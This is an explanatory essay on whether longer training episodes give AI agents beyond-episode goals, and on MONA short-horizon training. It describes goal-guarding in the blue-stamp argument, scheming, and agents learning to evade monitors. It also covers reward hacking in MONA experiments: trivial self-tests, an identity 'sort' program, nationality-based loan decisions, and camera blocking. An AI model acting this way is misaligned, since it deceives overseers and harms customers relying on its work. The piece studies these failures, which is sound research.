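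Language models could also pick up long-range goals from their training text, which was written by people who save for retirement and worry about their grandchildren. A model that can convincingly imitate an ambitious executive can reproduce that executive's plans for the next decade, and *Non-myopia stories* suggests that a model trained for a short task might start acting like such a character. Models learn to imitate people before reinforcement learning begins, so episode length would matter only if longer tasks led them to imitate more far-sighted people. This might happen if a model on a year-long project behaves more like a founder than a help desk worker.

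The last argument, which the post credits to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is that caring about the future can raise an agent's reward during training. Suppose an agent is trained to collect stamps of every colour but cares only about blue ones. One day it can collect either 6 blue stamps or 10 stamps of which 3 are blue. If it cares only about that day, it takes the 6 blue stamps and earns a reward of 6. If it cares about blue stamps forever and knows that training would correct its preference for blue, it takes the 10 stamps to protect its goal and earns 10. Gradient descent could therefore favour the agent with the longer-range goal.

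Gradient descent could also raise the reward to 10 by correcting the goal. According to the post, the intended goal may be complicated to build into a network, so removing a time limit might be the easier change. But gradient descent works in small steps, and a small step toward a longer horizon may not raise the reward. The collector gives up three blue stamps today only if it cares enough about later ones. If it cares only slightly about tomorrow, it may behave exactly as before and earn the same reward, so training would not favor the change.

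The blue-stamp argument also applies only once an agent understands how training works. Practice on long tasks might bring that point forward by making agents better planners, although agents can learn how training works from ordinary text. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses the worry that a model might develop a sufficiently ambitious beyond-episode goal before it has situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the training it is going through. The simplicity argument leads to that worry, because an unlimited goal could form in an agent that knows nothing about training.

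### What training pushes against

The main reason to doubt these arguments is that acting on a beyond-episode goal often reduces an agent's reward, so gradient descent makes it less likely, as it did with the stamp collector's letter-writing. This correction works only when the agent has chances during training to sacrifice reward for a later benefit.

Language-model agents can often prepare for the future without lowering their reward. Suppose an agent with a limit of 75 turns fixes a bug in 40, then spends five more writing a guide for whoever works on the code next. If the reward depends only on whether the bug is fixed and the discount factor γ is 1, writing the guide doesn't change the reward, so training doesn't discourage it. With a γ of 0.95, the five extra turns would reduce the credit for the first action by 23%.

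Tuning therefore influences long-range behaviour indirectly. Developers tend to choose a γ of 1 and higher turn limits, which both allow work whose benefits come after the episode. These settings don't reward that work, so they would only help an existing tendency towards it survive.

An agent gets no reward for preparing for what happens after an episode ends, however long the episode is. If training often included chances to gain something just after the end, the agent would learn exactly where to stop planning. Without such chances, its behaviour past that point depends on how it generalizes.

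*Scheming AIs* suggests studying how the length of training tasks affects the time span of a model's goals, using models without situational awareness, then testing whether adversarial training can keep those goals within a chosen span. In adversarial training, developers look for situations where a model misbehaves and train it on them. A model with situational awareness could undermine the test by turning down a later benefit because it expects training to punish accepting it.

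As the debate over the stamp collector showed, far-sighted behaviour can come from habit as well as from planning. AlphaGo's policy network suggests moves that prepare for positions far later in the game without searching through those positions. Another part of the program does the searching. We also can't tell whether a system plans from how it was trained. For example, OthelloGPT, a language model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, learned a representation of the board.

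Removing the future benefit can separate a plan from a habit. If the agent learns that someone will delete the code when the run ends, a planner stops writing the guide, while an agent acting from habit may carry on. An agent with only short-term goals may also prepare for tomorrow because someone rewards it today. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of a person who offers a stamp collector stamps now if it can guarantee payment the next day.

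Hubinger has argued that detecting whether an agent plans past the current step at all seems much easier than working out how far each plan reaches. The first check is enough if developers want an agent that doesn't plan over several steps, but they need the second if they allow planning within an episode. Developers who train agents on long tasks need the second check, because the agents have to plan to do the work.

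### Time preferences in language models

Researchers have tested how language models weigh the present against the future, mostly by asking them to choose between money now and more money later. *EconEvals* (2025) asks a model to choose for a user between $100 today and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The choices imply an interest rate. At a continuously compounded rate r, $100 now is worth

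100 × e^(rT)

dollars in T years. A model that accepts more than $128 in five years and refuses less has an implied rate of about 5%.

*EconEvals* also includes prompts that state an interest rate and tell the model to use it. These prompts test competence, since a model can fail to act patiently because it miscalculates. Patience in such a test isn't the same as a long-range goal, because a model that uses 5% for one user and 20% for another is taking the value of the future from its instructions.

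Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that language models discount the future much less than people do. They used a standard questionnaire that assumes a reward A after a delay of D days is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

which has the same form as the discounting in Gabaix and Laibson's model. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so $100 in 100 days was worth about $43 to them now. The models' values were three to eight times lower, which makes the same reward worth roughly $70 to $86.

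These preferences were unstable. Reasoning before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient but made one with 8 billion more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not follow the expected pattern in which a larger premium makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less so.

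A model may also be answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model chose between 20 cents and a slightly smaller sum three weeks sooner. When asked how it decided, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated where an impatient person would switch. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but this one fits the argument that models imitate people. But if the models in the questionnaire were only imitating typical people, they should have been about as impatient as the human group. They may instead have been copying financial advice, which tends to recommend patience.

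Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models took a deadline into account. They offered models $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, and asked which choice made sense within one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the 4-billion-parameter model, chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

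The leading models were therefore the best at ignoring a benefit that came too late to count, which is the opposite of spillover. The test measured whether models could follow a stated time limit, so it doesn't show how they would act when pursuing an aim of their own. But it is evidence against the idea that more capable models have trouble considering only a given period.

In the same experiments, Qwen3-4B represented time horizons from seconds to centuries in ordered clusters, but it often ignored the deadline when choosing an answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a direction to the model's internal activity, which multiplied the odds that it favoured a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger interventions damaged its writing.

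These studies compare finished models that differ in size, data and training method as well as in the length of their training tasks, so they can't show whether training on longer tasks made any of the models more patient. The choices are also hypothetical and concern a user's money, so they have no consequences for the model.

### Looking past the next word

A language model learns to predict one token at a time, which might seem to rule out looking ahead. But the probability of any two tokens after some context c is

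P(x₁, x₂ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁)

and the same rule extends to passages of any length. A perfect next-token predictor is therefore also a perfect predictor of whole passages. If a story is heading for a betrayal in its last chapter, the model needs to anticipate the betrayal to predict the hints in the first. It gives up no accuracy on the current token by doing so.

A better sign of concern for later tokens would be a model giving up accuracy on the current token to make later ones easier to predict. Suppose a text continues with an unpredictable list of names 60% of the time and with a simple count from one to ten 40% of the time. An accurate model would assign those probabilities, but a model that favored easier later predictions might give the count more than 40%. In ordinary training this would only reduce its accuracy, because the text is fixed in advance, whatever the model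 predicts.

The situation changes when a model's output affects what it does later, as in reinforcement learning, because the model then chooses the text it will have to continue. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's choice between a short-term and a long-term option was visible in its internal activity at the marker that opens its turn, before it had written any of its answer. This shows that the model formed a decision slightly before expressing it, which is much less than planning for a later turn, and less still than planning for a later episode.

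*Non-myopia stories* describes a case that would directly test steering across episodes. If a model's performance determines which documents it sees next in training, it could do badly at first to get easier documents later. Krueger and colleagues tested the same kind of trade-off in very small networks, but their main result was about outer-loop selection. To learn whether longer tasks have a similar effect, researchers would need to vary episode length without using outer-loop selection.

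The tests that developers publish with new models may not measure long-range goals, even when they seem relevant. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorized target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But an agent may break the rules only to finish its current task, and one with a distant goal may follow them because breaking them would risk that goal. A change in this score therefore can't show that a model's goals have become longer-range or shorter-range. OpenAI also changed far more than episode length between the two models.

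### An experiment on episode length

The most direct experiment would be to train copies of one model on episodes that differ only in length, then offer each copy a gain after the episode ends in exchange for a loss before it ends. Episode length is hard to isolate, though, because longer episodes usually mean different tasks, more text and more training.

Researchers could avoid most of this by giving every copy the same 160-turn projects, with a small reward every 10 turns. The kinds of work and the context length would then be the same for all copies. The researchers would divide the projects into blocks of 10, 40 or 160 turns, depending on the copy, clearly mark the end of each block, and credit each action only with rewards from its own block. Files would carry over from one block to the next, so work done in one block could increase the rewards in later ones.

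An agent that invests in one block starts the next with better files and earns more there. The training algorithm might wrongly credit those earnings to what the agent does in the later block, as happened with the Q-learning agents that kept cooperating. Comparing several attempts that start from identical files would prevent this. The researchers would also need to decide the number of training runs in advance and keep every resulting agent, because choosing the best ones would bring back the outer loop.

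After training, each agent would receive offers such as losing 1 point now to gain 5 points 20 turns after its block ends. By varying the gain and the delay, the researchers could measure how far past the end of its block the agent would accept a delayed gain, and how large that gain had to be.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Agents invest for gains within their block but not after it | Longer training extends skill and leaves goals inside the episode |
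| Agents trained on longer blocks invest more for gains after the end | Longer training produces longer-range goals or habits |
| All agents invest equally for gains after the end | Goals or habits reach past the episode whatever its length |

Several checks would make the results easier to interpret. Offers that pay off within the block would show whether an agent understood this kind of trade. Asking it when the block ended would show whether it had missed the boundary, as Qwen3-4B often seemed to miss the deadline. Telling it that someone would delete the files would help show whether it was acting on a plan or out of habit.

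The training should come in two versions. One with no offers that cross a boundary would show how goals generalize on their own. One with many such offers, similar to the adversarial training proposed in *Scheming AIs*, would show whether the penalty for sacrificing present reward is enough to keep an agent from caring about anything beyond the episode.

Cost would be a serious obstacle. Suppose 10% of training runs with short blocks produced an agent that invested past the boundary, compared with 20% of runs with long blocks. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 200 training runs of each kind, because testing one agent with a thousand offers would show only how that agent turned out. The first experiments would therefore have to use small models. Small models are also less likely to recognize the test and hide what they would otherwise do, but a negative result from them would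 be weak evidence about a model that understands its own training.

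## What a short training horizon prevents and what it costs

Developers who keep whatever scores best will keep a short training horizon only if it lowers scores very little, or if they have to pay for the harm a longer one does. They see the lower score straight away, but the undetected reward hacking that a longer horizon allows may harm customers or people who never used the product.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with MONA, which trains an agent on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval.

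### Programs, loans and auctions

In the test-writing task, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 programming problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. The agent wrote ten tests for each problem and then a program. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program earned reward for passing the agent's own tests, minus a small penalty for length.

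The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method. Ordinary training scored higher on the measured reward but lower on high-quality tests that were not used in training. Both kinds of agent began to improve after 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the ordinary agents were typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, one ordinary agent tested its program only on a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Leaving out the sorting made the program eight characters shorter, which reduced its length penalty by 0.016 points, so the wrong program received a slightly higher reward than a correct one.

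In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Filan asked Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why a short horizon prevents the agent from writing trivial tests, since such tests can be correct and might get as much reward. Lindner replied that nothing in MONA's training pushes the agent toward trivial tests, and that the model rating the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher despite its instructions. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA's success here may therefore have depended partly on the rating model's preference for thorough tests, and on an agent that didn't write trivial tests by default.

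The model was already too good at these problems for training to improve it, so the researchers also told it that it was a bad programmer. Without that instruction, ordinary training still taught the model to hack, while MONA prevented the hack but taught the model nothing new. A developer whose model was already this good could have prevented the hack just as well by not training it on this task.

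The loan task had a similar outcome. In the main version, the agent had to leave nationality out of its summary of an application, then use that summary to make the decision itself. In the data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A matching decision earned 1 point and a mismatch lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary agents scored above 0.4, and their scores fell sharply when the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect their scores.

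A short horizon has nothing to prevent if ordinary training doesn't find the hack. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to divide up the auctions and win at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this and earned more when they did, but they always went back to competitive bidding, as the MONA agents did. The researchers blame problems with their training setup. Lindner says reinforcement learning for language models has improved since the project began, so agents trained with better methods might learn to collude.

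### How noisy approval pushes the horizon up

The Camera Dropbox grid shows most directly how reward can favor a longer planning horizon. The agent is supposed to push only one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in both. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step, for at most 50 steps. The time penalty can't make the hack unprofitable, because it totals at most half a point and the second box earns a full point.

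The researchers based approval on a policy that pushes in only one box. That policy would gain nothing from a blocked camera, so the approval gives an agent no reason to block it. They varied the horizon from one step to the full 50 and plotted how often the agent failed, did the task as intended, or hacked.

With perfect approval, the agent needed a horizon of only one step to do the task as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to hack from starting positions where blocking the camera leads to more reward within a few moves. At long enough horizons, it hacked from every starting position.

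When the approval contained random errors, the agent needed a longer horizon. A move in the wrong direction typically lowers the score the agent can still reach by only about 0.02 points, so even a small error can make that move look like the best one. With a longer horizon, the agent can also count the actual reward for pushing in a box, which contains no errors.

According to Lindner, errors in approval hardly changed the horizon at which hacking began, because that depends on how many steps the hack takes. They mainly raised the shortest horizon at which the agent was competent, which narrowed the safe range. Lindner gives roughly 5 to 15 steps as an example of a range that still worked with noisy approval.

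The next table shows what a developer would see while tuning the horizon. The rewards and penalties come from the experiment, but the step counts are invented. The intended score subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one.

| Behaviour | Steps taken | Measured score | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes in no box | 50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Pushes in one box | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
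| Blocks the camera and pushes in two | 20 | 1.80 | −0.20 |

Suppose a developer with noisy approval starts at a horizon of one step and lengthens it for as long as the measured score improves. The first increases make a failing agent competent. Further increases make it hack, but the measured score keeps rising from 0.90 toward 1.80, so the developer can't tell from the score when to stop. Hacking also starts in only some positions and spreads to others, so the average score could climb gradually and look like ordinary progress.

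The safe range of horizons depends on how hard the hack is. In a version with semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon could be without producing a hack. Developers usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative guess.

Poor approval can be worse than none. An agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. Lindner was surprised by how little random errors hurt overall, but considers them a fairly mild test. An overseer who consistently overrates the first step of a hack would be more dangerous than one who makes scattered mistakes.

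MONA can also remove a hack that an agent has already learned. In one experiment, an agent that always blocked the camera was retrained with a one-step horizon and perfect approval, and it learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. A developer who discovers a hack late could therefore shorten the horizon at that point, if good approval is available.

### What a tuner would choose

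Heath summarized the released results for Camera Dropbox and then tested approval learned from examples. The last two columns in this table show the average points from boxes, calculated from Heath's rates by assuming that every hack pushes in two boxes. They exclude the time penalty.

| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended | Measured points | Intended points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1.91 | 0.08 |
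| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Ordinary training scored nearly twice as many measured points as MONA with perfect approval, so a tuner who saw only those points would choose ordinary training. Yet the MONA agent did the task as intended 13 times as often. The first two rows come from the original team's saved data, so they confirm the published result without new training runs.

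The agent with learned approval would score far fewer measured points than the ordinary agent, and it was barely better at doing the task as intended. Its average score on the intended task, including the time penalty, was −0.363, which implies that it used nearly all of its 50 steps in a typical run. Both MONA agents had a horizon of one step, so almost all of the lost performance in this comparison comes from replacing perfect approval with learned approval.

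That cost is probably an overestimate, because much of the gap could come from Heath's short training runs (768 to 3,072 steps). The best run had roughly 1/650 as much training as the original agents, and most settings were tested only once. Results from one toy grid also can't show how learned approval would work for a language-model agent.

Scoring on held-out ground truth, a trusted measure of what the developer wants, reverses the choice between ordinary training and MONA with good approval, as it would have in the coding task. But the held-out data has to measure what the developer wants. In the loan task, agents that used nationality would still score higher on new applications with the same biased labels.

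A trusted measure can be practical for choosing a horizon even when it is much too expensive for training. Suppose experts would judge 70% of one agent's programs correct and 30% of another's. Reviewing 50 programs from each would almost certainly show which agent was better, whereas training might need many thousands of ratings.

Rare hacks are much harder to find this way. If an agent hacks in 2% of its tasks, 100 reviews have a 13% chance of including no hacks. For a hack that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, a developer would need about 3,000 reviews for a 95% chance of including one, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it. Held-out scoring therefore protects short horizons best where hacking is common, and helps least against the rare, well-disguised failures that are the MONA paper's main concern.

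### The price of relying on an overseer

MONA would still reduce performance somewhat even if developers scored agents correctly, because an agent that learns only from approval can miss excellent strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues believe that an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding AlphaGo's famous 37th move.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks a short horizon would lose less than this example suggests. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a strong overseer might have approved of it. Some of the new openings that Go programs found made sense to people only after they had looked about ten moves further. A ten-move horizon might therefore recover many of these strategies while being far shorter than a full game, which lasts around 200 moves.

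To measure the lost performance, Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpassed that player. Lindner liked the idea and thought such a program might play well above human level, because people can judge ideas better than they can invent them. For example, Lindner often recognizes an excellent research proposal that Lindner would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues did not run such an experiment.

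Collecting approval also costs money, and Lindner expects this cost to outweigh what short-horizon training saves on computation. An ordinary research agent might work for a day and receive one score for the result. Lindner suggests letting a MONA agent work for perhaps an hour before someone judges whether its approach is good, so the same amount of work requires many more judgments. Faster learning may offset part of this cost. In some of the experiments, MONA agents found good first steps sooner and then explored from there.

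The full downside of a short training horizon is still unknown, because the experiments used small tasks designed to make hacking easy to see. Lindner's team had hoped to test MONA on realistic agents, but when the project began, even ordinary training on tasks with many turns rarely worked.

### Adoption so far

A mild form of short-horizon training has long been standard for chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. Lindner calls the usual version "kind of MONA already", because it typically trains the model on one response at a time. This was a small drawback when users wanted only one good response, but it is a larger one when an agent needs dozens of turns to finish a job. Most training frameworks for such agents now give every turn credit for the final result.

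There is little public sign that others have taken up MONA itself. Farquhar and colleagues presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, but they considered it probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They recommended more monitoring first, except where developers can't accept even rare disguised failures and don't trust a monitor to catch them all. As of December 2026, no AI company appears to have said that it trains a released model with MONA, and Heath's small study appears to be the only direct extension of the experiments. Companies reveal little about their training, so some may use similar methods privately.

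Monitoring may also become less reliable if developers use it as a reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent that loses points whenever a monitor catches it might learn to avoid being caught. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. So developers who choose monitoring over short horizons have reason to keep at least some monitors out of training. The loan task is not evidence for this warning. The ordinary agents almost never mentioned nationality, but the results were much the same when an experiment accidentally rewarded them for mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

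### Whether hacking can make short horizons pay

The competitive argument against short horizons is based on customers' demand for finished work. If one company accepts lower scores and its rivals don't, its agents look worse and it loses customers and revenue. Those customers then use agents with long horizons anyway.

Hacking also costs money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $100 for each task its agent completes and that a short horizon would reduce this to $95. If the long-horizon agent hacks in 2% of tasks and each hack does $400 of damage, the average damage is $8 per task, so preventing it is worth the $5 in lost earnings. But if the company bears only half of the damage, a short horizon saves it $4 per task and costs it $5, so the company keeps the long one. Contracts, liability laws and customers who leave after a bad experience can all increase the company's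 share of the damage.

A short-horizon agent may sometimes be the better product. In the coding task, the MONA agents wrote better programs than the ordinary agents, and Lindner thinks it plausible that the method will improve real performance in the near term. In that case, a company that measured quality well would choose a short horizon for commercial reasons alone, and competition would spread the practice.

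However, a company has to know that the long horizon is causing the damage. Suppose ordinary training teaches an agent to delete awkward records from a dataset so that its later checks pass. Customers might notice wrong totals months afterward, and engineers might fix each one as a separate bug. The engineers could find the common cause by training a second agent with a short horizon and checking whether such errors became rarer, but they have little reason to try this if the errors seem unrelated.

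If the damage is obvious, the company will probably try cheaper remedies first, such as correcting the reward. Short horizons are most likely to be selected when reward hacking causes losses that a company notices but can't fix one at a time. Even then, a company building its first approval system may do it badly, and its early short-horizon agents could score poorly on tasks where a more experienced team's agents would do well.
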